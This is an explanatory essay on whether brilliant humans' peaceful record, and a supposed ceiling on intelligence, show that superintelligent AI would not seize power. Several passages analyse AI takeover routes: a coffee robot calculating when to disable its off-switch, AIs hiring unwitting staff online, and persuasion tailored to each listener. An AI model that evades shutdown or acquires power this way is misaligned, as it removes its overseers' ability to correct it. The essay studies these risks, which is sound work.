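# Whether Human Intelligence Is Near a Ceiling, and the Argument from Einstein

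## What is the argument from Einstein?

The argument from Einstein is an objection by analogy to the fear that very intelligent AI would take power from people or wipe them out. Some people, such as Albert Einstein, have always been far more intelligent than the rest, and they neither ruled the world nor ended it. A related idea, the ceiling claim, is that the best human minds are already close to the highest intelligence possible, so no machine could be much more intelligent than Einstein. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can hold either without the other, and several prominent people do.

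The best-known version of the argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the idea of AI killing off humanity was "preposterous". He said that intelligence had nothing to do with wanting to dominate, even among humans. If it did, Einstein and other scientists "would have been both rich and powerful, and they were neither". In January 2024 he told TIME that evolution gave humans the urge to dominate because they live in hierarchical groups, and that orangutans, which do not, lack it. An AI, he said, would have only the goals that people gave it. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is still not worried "at all" about extinction.

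### The premises

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Some people are far more intelligent than others.
2. Those people have not seized power or destroyed the world.
3. A very intelligent AI would resemble them in the respects that matter.
4. So a very intelligent AI would not seize power or destroy the world either.

Few people dispute the historical premise. Gizmodo replied that Einstein was a worldwide celebrity in his lifetime, which is true, but being famous is very different from ruling. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim of resemblance, and the phrase "the respects that matter" doesn't specify which respects those are.

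LeCun's explanation is motive: brilliant people mostly do not want to rule. Other writers think that brilliant people could not rule even if they tried. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, observes that "the physicists are not running the world" and attributes power to authority and trust. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, makes a similar point about the Manhattan Project, which spent most of its money on factories, not physicists. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski had already joked about both motive and ability in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words. In the talk, Einstein cannot get an unwilling cat into a carrier, and Ceglowski's roommate, the smartest person Ceglowski ever met, lies around playing World of Warcraft.

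These two versions are in tension. LeCun's remark has the form "if they had wanted power, they would have had it", which holds only if intelligence tends to bring power to those who seek it. Patel and Mukunda doubt this, and if they are right, Einstein's lack of power is no evidence about what he wanted. If LeCun is right, the danger depends on the AI's motives, because an AI that wanted power would be good at getting it. The TIME interviewer objected that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in charge. LeCun replied that nobody would build such an urge into an AI, and that if somebody did, smarter and better-behaved AIs would defeat that AI.

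A defender can still argue that either intelligence does not bring power, or it does but intelligent people turn out not to want it. Each version requires the machine to resemble Einstein in a different way. If the argument is that intelligent people don't want power, the machine must have similar motives. If it is that intelligence doesn't bring power, the machine's advantage over other people must be similar to Einstein's, since the failure of slightly cleverer people to take over would tell us little about something enormously cleverer. The claim that human intelligence is near a ceiling supports this second comparison by implying that a machine could not be much cleverer than Einstein.

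### The ceiling claim

The ceiling claim has premises of its own:

1. Intelligence has a highest possible level.
2. The best human minds are close to it.
3. So no machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein.

The AI researcher François Chollet holds a version of this view. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him comparing gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. In his comparison, further work on the ball hardly shows past a certain point.

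Two prominent advocates of the argument from Einstein, LeCun and Ceglowski, reject the claim that human intelligence is near a ceiling, though that claim would be the argument's strongest defense. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun wrote that there is "no doubt" AI will one day exceed humans in every domain that humans can handle. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and deny that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is objectively good at chess. They say he is good by human standards, but humans are bad at chess. Ceglowski grants that no law of physics caps intelligence at the human level, and says the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart.

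The argument from Einstein depends on the ceiling claim because it assumes that a machine would surpass us only by about as much as Einstein surpassed other people. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post, complained that the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a supercomputer to stand to us as a man stands to a mouse, when it might only stand to us as Einstein does to everyone else. It is reasonable to ask Bostrom to justify the larger gap, but equally reasonable to ask anyone who reasons from Einstein's record to justify the smaller one. Einstein's record is not evidence about a much larger gap, just as a mouse that had only met cleverer mice would have no evidence about people. The ceiling claim, if true, justifies assuming the smaller gap because it rules out the larger one.

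The ceiling claim in turn depends on Einstein's peaceful record to support a conclusion about safety, and that record comes from a few individuals scattered among billions of other people. Even if machines do stop at Einstein's level, a company could run millions of Einsteins at once. Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes them, include a team of Einstein-level geniuses and a mind that gets to general relativity within an hour of first thinking about the problem. Neither has to be deeper than Einstein. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a long list of doubts about the standard argument for AI danger, compares AI systems by their combined capability. It says that systems that together slightly outdid the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems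 as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

### Intelligence, superintelligence and IQ

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of machine intelligence by whether they concern what a system can do or how it learns. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a definition of the first kind, an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet focuses on learning and defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

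An exchange in November 2026 shows how much a system's achievements can differ from its learning efficiency. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that this was a strange kind of superintelligence if cars still could not fully drive themselves, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Both observations can be true, because Musk was judging the system by what it had achieved and LeCun was largely considering how much data machines need to learn what a teenager learns quickly.

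Here intelligence means skill at reaching goals across many kinds of task. The definition counts skill regardless of how much data a system needed to acquire it, because the worry about AI concerns what a system could do to the world. Learning efficiently also matters, especially in new situations, but this is called sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

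The goal-based definition makes it easy to confuse intelligence with power. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point and added that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The argument from Einstein would then fail, because the people who seized power would be the most intelligent by definition. To avoid this, the definition has to separate skill from means, such as Stalin's party, police force and army. Skill is what an agent adds when the starting position and resources are held equal, as when two chess players begin with the same pieces. Whether skill in this sense wins power is an empirical question.

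A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s. The wording here is close to Bostrom's, which Rafizadeh quotes in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* The qualifier "nearly every" matters. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single scale, since AI is likely to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. If they are right, there is no single answer to how far above Einstein an AI could be, and the two have to be compared task by task.

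IQ scores can't be used to measure how many times smarter one person is than another, because they only rank people within a population. Test-makers set the average at 100 and, on most modern tests, set one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, or about the top 2% of people. Some older tests used 24 points per standard deviation, so the same performance would score 148 on them. It would be wrong to call that person either 30% or 48% smarter than average, because a score of zero does not mean an absence of intelligence. Without a true zero, ratios between scores are meaningless, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

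So "twice the IQ" means nothing. Read literally as a rank, an IQ of 200 on the 15-point scale would belong to fewer than one person in 70 billion, and there are only about eight billion people alive. Chollet's complaint about talk of a future AI with "10,000 IQ" is fair for the same reason. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, quotes a warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, about a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than humans, and the same objection applies if that number is taken as a measurement. But IQ's inability to express a mind far beyond Einstein's is a limit of the scale, not evidence that such a mind is impossible. Speed, error rates, cost and the number of copies running do have true zeros, so "a thousand times" is meaningful for them.

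### Limits and headroom

"Close to the limit" can mean three things, and arguments for the ceiling claim can slide between them.

A biological limit is the highest intelligence a brain can reach, given that the skull has to fit through the birth canal and the body has to supply the brain with energy. A task limit is the best result the task allows. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two careful players always draw, however intelligent they are. A physical limit is the highest intelligence any mind could reach under the laws of nature, whatever it is made of.

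Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Ceglowski gives the example of the cheetah, which someone before the industrial age might have taken for the fastest thing possible. A cheetah may well be near the limit for a running animal, but a motorcycle is faster. Brains and computers differ in speed too. AI Impacts (2022), in a page on whether superhuman AI is likely, cites an estimate that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip ticks about two billion times, or around ten million times as often. (A tick is a much smaller step than a thought, so this does not make the chip ten million times as clever.) Similarly, perfect human play at tic-tac-toe does not show that people are near the limit at Go. The ceiling claim requires showing either that the physical limit lies near the human level, or that people are already close to the task limit in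 most of the tasks that bear on power. AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence, but says it has seen no careful accounting.

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. It varies by task and by what one measures. Fork design has little headroom in quality, since AI Impacts guesses that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. Booking a restaurant table also has almost no headroom in quality, but a machine could still do it far faster or more cheaply. Mental arithmetic had a lot of headroom. One could have guessed this before calculators existed, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads at a time, and that limit isn't inherent to multiplication. For the tasks that matter most, AI Impacts calls the amount of headroom an open question and guesses that it is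 large.

Measuring headroom takes a scale that continues past the best human, and competitive games have one. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns the difference between two players' ratings into a prediction of the score between them. With a win worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing, a player rated d points below the opponent can expect, per game,

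expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players have d = 0, which gives an expected score of 1/2. For a deficit of 400 points, the exponent is 1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. That is about nine points in a hundred games, which could come from nine wins or eighteen draws. A deficit of 800 gives 1/101, or about 1%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. AI Impacts puts the gap between the best and worst human chess players at about 2,000 points. At that gap, the formula predicts that the worst player would score about one point in 100,000 games, but nobody plays enough such games to check this.

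Elo ratings have no true zero either, so "twice the Elo" is as meaningless as "twice the IQ". But differences in Elo reflect game results rather than rank in a human population, so a program can be 400 points above the world champion in the same sense that the champion is 400 points above an ordinary international master.

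## Why have very intelligent people not ruled or destroyed the world?

No rating measures people's skill at gaining power the way Elo ratings measure skill at chess. People who want to run a country also start with different families, wealth and friends, so it is hard to tell how much intelligence affects whether they succeed. At least three explanations fit the record of Einstein and people like him. They may not have wanted power, they may have been unable to get it, or there may have been too few of them to support a firm conclusion. All three could be partly true, and they have different implications for a very intelligent machine.

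### Did they not want power?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make the fullest version of the case from motive in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in Scientific American. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. Intelligence therefore supplies only the means, and the goal must come from elsewhere. In animals it comes from natural selection, which built the drive to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and rank helped them have offspring, so people tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do, and that AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals the drive.

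LeCun and Zador point to Asian elephants, an intelligent species in which females live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They infer that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), also separates goals from intelligence, and complains that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

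Einstein himself fits this explanation well. In 1952 Israel offered him its presidency, a largely ceremonial post, and he declined.

Most of LeCun's critics agree that intelligence and goals are separate. They object that an AI could seek power without a drive to dominate, because power is useful for almost any goal. In an interview that Parlons Futur quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". If the robot chooses its actions by how likely they are to get the coffee fetched, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, although nobody gave it any wish to survive. By the same reasoning, it has some use for money, for computing power and for getting obstructive people out of the way. Researchers call these convergent instrumental goals because agents with very different final goals would all pursue them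 as means.

But a reason to disable the switch need not be decisive. Suppose that 2% of the time, people happen to switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and that nothing else can go wrong. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 98% of the time. If it tries to disable the switch, people catch it one time in ten and shut it down, so it succeeds only 90% of the time. A robot that cared only about coffee would therefore leave the switch alone. A more capable but otherwise identical robot, which people caught only one time in a thousand, would disable the switch because it would then succeed 99.9% of the time.

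This makes it harder to use Einstein as evidence about motives. A physicist who wants to finish a theory of gravity has nothing to gain from a coup that would almost certainly fail. Einstein would have kept doing physics whether or not he had scruples about power, so the fact that he did is weak evidence that he had them. It is even weaker evidence that a mind with a much better chance of succeeding would not try to take power.

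Ceglowski's idle roommate is meant as a counterexample to the idea that every intelligent agent seeks more power. Ceglowski thinks that complex minds will have complex motivations, and that an AI built to make paper clips might well spend its time writing poems about them instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about AI risk, replies in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that a company is complicated but can still pursue something as simple as its own net present value. MIRI grants that people don't maximise anything, and that engineers might build AI systems with similarly limited ambitions. But it argues that somebody would have to work out how, and that commercial incentives favour systems that solve more problems, faster, over systems that only play World of Warcraft.

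The commercial point seems right. MIRI also claims that maximising is easier to specify than laziness. This is true of the idealised agents in economics textbooks, but less obviously true of a model that learned from human writing and may have picked up some lazy human habits.

Since LeCun expects machines to overtake people eventually, his case for safety has to rest on the machines' goals and on who directs them. In the 2019 essay's worst case, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. This is a significant concession because a machine with only the goals people gave it would not turn down an ambitious employer the way Einstein could.

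### Intelligence and leadership

The available evidence on whether intelligence helps people who try for power is indirect, because it is about managers and high earners rather than rulers.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a leader can be too intelligent for the group. In his model, people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, but not one further above them. People who are more intelligent than the leader can follow too, but they are also likely to criticise. The leader's influence is then the share of the group in the band just below the leader, minus the share above. If z is the leader's distance above the group average in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below that point, then

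influence = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

On a bell curve, this is greatest at z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2. A standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so the ideal leader is about 18 points above the group's average.

Antonakis, House and Simonton (*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, 2017) tested this on 379 mid-level managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight colleagues, mainly subordinates, rated each manager anonymously. The researchers had complete data, including IQ scores from a 12-minute test, for 171 of the managers, whose IQs averaged about 111. They estimated the staff's average IQ at about 106, so the model predicted that ratings would peak at a manager's IQ of about 124. Ratings peaked at about 120, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and were clearly falling by 128.

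This is weak evidence about Einstein. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 managers had IQs above 128, where ratings were clearly falling, and there may have been no genius among them. IQ explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings beyond what personality, age and sex explained. The ratings also measured how colleagues saw the managers, not how well they did the job. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders more by results. Research on American presidents is consistent with this. The more brilliant ones seem to have performed better in office, but they won by narrower margins.

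The model's penalty for high intelligence also depends on the assumption that leaders do not simplify their message for less intelligent listeners, because that would seem condescending to some and unsophisticated to others. If a leader could get around this, influence would keep rising with intelligence, with diminishing returns. The assumption might not hold for a machine, because a chatbot that talks to each person separately can explain the same plan differently to everyone, without anyone having to hear a version meant for somebody else.

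### Executives and top earners

Sweden has much larger samples, because for decades its army tested almost every man at 18. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, matched the scores of 1.3 million men to their later careers, including 26,000 chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, as would be about five people in a school class of 30. Army psychologists also rated traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, and these ratings predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. When the researchers combined the two measures with height, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%. But more than a hundred times as many managers had a better combination than that and did not run a large company during the seven years of the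 study.

Still, the top 4% of men in cognitive ability held 17% of the large-company posts, about four times their share. Knüpfer and colleagues suggested to Science Norway that many of the smartest people cannot imagine working as a chief executive and think the pay isn't worth the pressure. If so, who reached the top depended partly on who tried, which makes it hard to separate the effect of motive from that of ability.

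Studies disagree about how cognitive ability relates to income among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used the same Swedish army tests for 59,000 men. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) similarly reports that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, professor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability.

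The economist Marko Terviö then made the same comparison with Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. In Terviö (2023), *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, the two countries' curves look almost identical for the lower 90% of earners, but the Finnish curve gets steeper near the top. Finnish men in the top 1% of earners had an average test score at about the 80th percentile, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings. A later paper by Terviö and two Norwegian colleagues found the same steepening in Norway. According to the excerpt in Cowen (2024), *IQ matters more at the very top*, the paper covered more than 350,000 men in each country, and the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Almost none of the top earners had very low scores, but some high scorers earned very little.

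Terviö called the cause of the disagreement with Sweden a mystery in the 2023 draft. The disagreement matters less to the argument from Einstein than it might seem, because both sides put the average top earner only about one standard deviation above average. The tests also could not identify an Einstein. The Swedish scale has nine bands, and the highest holds everyone in the top 4%, so a one-in-25 man and a one-in-a-million man got the same score.

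Long-term studies of gifted children cover a slightly higher range of ability. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of 135 or more. Many became successful professionals, but none won a Nobel Prize, although William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had tested as boys and turned away, both did. The later Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, also American, followed children who at 13 were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By about the age of 50, roughly 4% of them had tenure at major research universities and 2% were top executives at well-known companies. These rates are many times those of the general population, but the great majority of the group still had ordinary professional lives.

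### Why the most powerful are rarely the most intelligent

We would see similar averages among people at the top even if intelligence mattered as much as anything else for getting there, so these averages don't show that it hardly matters.

Suppose that power depends equally on three independent traits: intelligence (I), social skill (S) and a fortunate background (B). Measure each in standard deviations from the average, and assume that each follows a bell curve. Then

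power = (I + S + B) / √3

where dividing by √3 gives power a standard deviation of 1 as well. The correlation between intelligence and power is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so people at a given level of power have on average 0.58 times that level of intelligence. Leaders who are 4 standard deviations up in power, a level that about one person in 32,000 reaches, average only 4/√3 = 2.3 in intelligence. That is an IQ of about 135, which about one person in a hundred has. An extreme total usually comes from being very high on all three traits, because there are far more people like that than people who are extraordinary on one.

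A person with an IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. To reach the same level of power, this person needs S + B to be at least 4√3 − 4 = 2.9, which has a probability of about 2%. A person of average intelligence needs S + B to be at least 6.9, which has a probability of about one in two million. The person with an IQ of 160 is therefore about 40,000 times as likely to become that powerful, yet about 98% of people with that IQ never do. Someone who knew only the 98% figure might well conclude that intelligence doesn't help people gain power.

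Real leaders seem to be selected less strongly for intelligence than this. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 0.1% for income, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 1 standard deviation above it in cognitive ability. That suggests a correlation nearer 0.3. People who seized political power may be closer to the model. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested 21 of the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and their IQs averaged about 128, well above the German average but far below Einstein's level.

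Applying the model to machines assumes that a surplus of one trait can make up for a shortage of another, however large the surplus. On that assumption, a machine 12 standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in everything else would have a power score of 12/√3 = 6.9, higher than one would expect of anybody alive. But if power is more like a product of the traits than a sum, a mind that nobody trusts and that owns nothing has no power, however intelligent it is. Data on conscripts cannot settle this, since no conscript is anywhere near 12 standard deviations from the average on any trait.

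### Are circumstances the real limit?

Chollet gave an explanation of this second kind in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves until they leave humans far behind. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, quotes much of the essay. Chollet argued that if brains were the deciding factor, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others had thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". They don't, so he thinks their surroundings must be limiting them. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, for example, probably spoke a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more in today's world than a smart person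 does.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with part of this in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). People who changed history typically had more than intelligence to help them, and Barak cites William James Sidis, a prodigy who entered Harvard at 11 but spent much of his adult life in minor clerical jobs. Barak still thinks better minds could affect progress. He argues that a large, fast simulated population of even average people would speed up science.

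Chollet is surely right that circumstances limit what anyone can achieve. An Einstein born in the Stone Age would not have discovered relativity. But differences between brains still affected who discovered it. Many physicists in 1905 had the same journals and puzzles as Einstein, and most of them had better jobs, but he was the one who wrote the paper on relativity.

Yudkowsky also argues that if people had already taken every opportunity their surroundings offer, technology in a hundred years would be no better than it is today. If it will be better, some discoveries are already within reach but have not been made. Chollet could answer that discoveries have to come in order, each making the next possible. That would slow a more intelligent mind down, but it would not prevent that mind from making the discoveries faster than people do. How much faster depends on the steps that thinking cannot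 shorten, such as growing cells or building a particle accelerator, and neither writer measures those.

Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's argument would not apply to chimpanzees. Humans have walked on the Moon, but someone who had seen only chimpanzees might have concluded that brains make little difference to what an ape can do, because even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. Those chimpanzees were all close in ability, and people may be too, though how far Einstein was from the rest is a separate question.

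### Cats, emus and the control of other species

The comparison with animals can also support the sceptics. Ceglowski says that Stephen Hawking could have studied cats for his whole career and still not have talked one into a carrier. Einstein, who could use his arms, would have had to resort to force, and might still have struggled. When the Australian army went after emus with machine guns in the 1930s, the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up. Ceglowski concludes that a much more intelligent being can still fail to get its way with a less intelligent one, especially if it has no body.

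MIRI answers that Hawking could have paid somebody to get his cat into its carrier. Einstein could have trained his with rewards, given enough time. People are easier to influence than cats because they understand arguments, work for wages and give in to blackmail, and all of these work through a screen. A large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee control, but a shared language makes control much easier, and AI systems already share one with us.

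The emus are an even weaker example than they look. The army sent only a few soldiers with two machine guns. The authorities later turned to bounties, and hunters claimed about 57,000 in six months of 1934. When one method failed, people switched to another, which the emus could not do. MIRI describes the same pattern with rats, which people first fought with clubs and cats, and later with traps, poison and birth control. Its newest example is a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit it and do the same. This could in principle wipe out a species that cannot understand what is happening to it.

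Intelligence has clearly given humans, as a species, power over other animals, and that power is growing. But no single human achieved it, which complicates the comparison. A person alone in a forest with a troop of chimpanzees, without tools or companions, would not obviously be in charge. Human power over animals depends on language, teaching and trade, which let millions of people pool what they learn over many generations. This is the strongest part of Chollet's case, but it is less reassuring about AI, because a model trained on human writing starts with much of that accumulated knowledge and does not need 20 years of school to acquire it.

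### The bomb

The historical premise of the argument from Einstein is true within limits, but his own life contains an awkward exception. In August 1939 he signed a letter, largely drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it moved slowly, and a British study in 1941 probably did more to bring about the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Einstein took no part in the project because the army had refused him a security clearance.

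Einstein's intelligence gave him influence but not control. The President read the letter because Einstein had signed it, but Einstein had no say in what followed. The project eventually employed more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, which only a government could supply. This supports Patel and Mukunda's view that authority and factories matter more than brilliance, although the factories would have had nothing to build without the physicists.

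John von Neumann got closer to power. Many of his colleagues thought he had the quickest mind they had ever met. He helped design the plutonium bomb, sat on the committee that recommended targets in Japan, and later became one of the commissioners who ran the American nuclear programme. He also favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but the decision belonged to other people, who decided against it. His case fits poorly with the idea that brilliant people are too gentle or too absorbed in their work to be dangerous.

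The scientists also had to consider whether they might destroy the world by accident. Idle Words recounts that somebody at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory and went ahead with the test. The world survived partly because they were careful, but also because nitrogen does not burn that way, whatever anyone's intentions.

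### A group that tried

Lack of motive alone does not explain why very intelligent people have not destroyed the world, because some have wanted to kill on a huge scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war, included science and medicine graduates of leading universities. The sect had a great deal of money and spent years trying to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks killed nobody. Its nerve agent attacks in 1994 and 1995, the second on the Tokyo subway, killed around twenty people, a tiny fraction of the number the group had hoped to kill, and injured thousands.

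Aum Shinrikyo is therefore evidence that wanting to commit mass murder, with money and scientific training, is not enough to succeed. Whether this is reassuring about AI depends on why the group failed. Applying textbook knowledge takes hands-on skill, and secrecy cut the members off from people who had it. The group also failed because of poor planning and judgement, which are failures of thinking. A more capable mind could presumably plan better and might make up for some of the missing experience, but we cannot infer how much from one sect's failure. The group's scientists were also well educated rather than geniuses, so the case tests at most what ordinary expertise can do.

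### How much does survival so far prove?

Even if a machine did resemble Einstein, there have been few people like him to learn from. Laplace's rule of succession, which MIRI explains with coin flips, is one simple way to estimate the chance of an event from a short record. If something has happened M times and failed to happen N times, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

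Suppose history has produced 30 people of Einstein's calibre and none of them seized control of the world. Then M = 0 and N = 30, and the rule gives the next one a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of doing so. This shows how little 30 cases can rule out on their own, though it is not a serious estimate of the danger from a physicist, because we know a lot about physicists besides their number. The figure of 30 is a guess, but even 300 cases would leave a chance of about one in 300. The rule also assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the others, and people dispute whether that is true of AI.

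The fact that nobody has destroyed the world has a further weakness as evidence. If somebody had killed everyone, no one would be left to look back, so anyone who studies history will find that the species survived, whether the risk was small or large. The fact that nobody has seized the world doesn't have this problem, because people could live under a global dictator and write about it. Near misses also leave survivors, which is one reason historians of nuclear weapons study them.

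Very intelligent people, including Einstein, have also had ordinary human reasons to want humanity to continue, which a machine might lack. Even a cruel genius needs air and food, usually cares about some other people, and would gain nothing from a world with nobody in it. LeCun and Zador are right that an AI would not inherit the human urge to dominate, but by the same reasoning it would not inherit human affection either. Developers would have to give it something that has the same effect as that affection, and do so correctly.

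People who want power also depend on other people. A dictator needs soldiers who obey and farmers who grow food, and can lose power if enough of them refuse. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so an AI that killed everybody today would soon stop running. This dependence would protect people less as machines took over more of the work. It is also a weaker protection against losing control of AI than it seems, because an AI can need people's help without needing their informed consent. MIRI points out that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire staff, and the staff would not have to know who was employing them.

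## How far is Einstein from an ordinary person?

How much we can learn about machines from Einstein's record depends on how large his advantage over other people was. Researchers disagree about its size, partly because they measure it in different ways.

### Yudkowsky's line

In *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes two diagrams from his lectures. One shows intelligence as we meet it in everyday life, on a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein. The other shows a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, and the village idiot right beside Einstein.

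His reason is that the two men's brains are almost the same. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks that at most a few minor genetic differences separate them, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a much more different design. He also thinks that evolution made us good at hunting deer and arguing over how to share the meat, but prepared us badly for science. Most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. So he admires Einstein for doing physics with such a brain at all, but expects that a mind built for physics could far surpass him.

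The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the longer line at the Singularity Summit, a 2006 conference on the future of AI, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless. He admits that fiction is not evidence, but he attributes the disagreement to science fiction, from which he learned at the age of 12 to imagine computers the size of planets.

Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog that first published the essay, found weaknesses in its argument. One pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would put the mouse close to Einstein too. Another, Anna Salamon, noticed that the line could measure either how much design work a brain takes or what a mind can accomplish. On the first measure, the gap between chimpanzees and people is obviously much larger than any gap between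 two people, because the genetic differences took far longer to evolve. This is much less obvious on the second measure, since neither the chimpanzee nor the village idiot has ever contributed anything to physics.

Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but doubted that the two scales would differ much. He pointed out that one can put Einstein as far ahead as one likes by choosing a measure such as how many times someone has invented general relativity. He also imagined a virus that killed so many intelligent people that the whole population's scores shifted down by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, including some who would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. That seems right about who would get the jobs, but it doesn't show that the new physicists would discover as much as the old ones.

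### Tenfold differences in output

On the accomplishment scale, the evidence favours Hofstadter. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored 0 and at least one scored 100. All these people were good enough to work in a laboratory or enter the contest, so the gap between a genius and an average adult is presumably larger.

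But large differences in output can come from small differences in ability. The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised the best-known IQ tests, compared people on many physical and mental measures in 1935. He found that somebody near the top of a thousand people usually did only two or three times as well as somebody near the bottom. Shockley's own explanation for his result shows how both findings can be true. He thought that publishing research takes about eight separate abilities, from choosing a good problem to making use of criticism, and that output depends on their product. A scientist who is only a third better than a colleague at each of the eight would then produce

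(4/3)^8 ≈ 10

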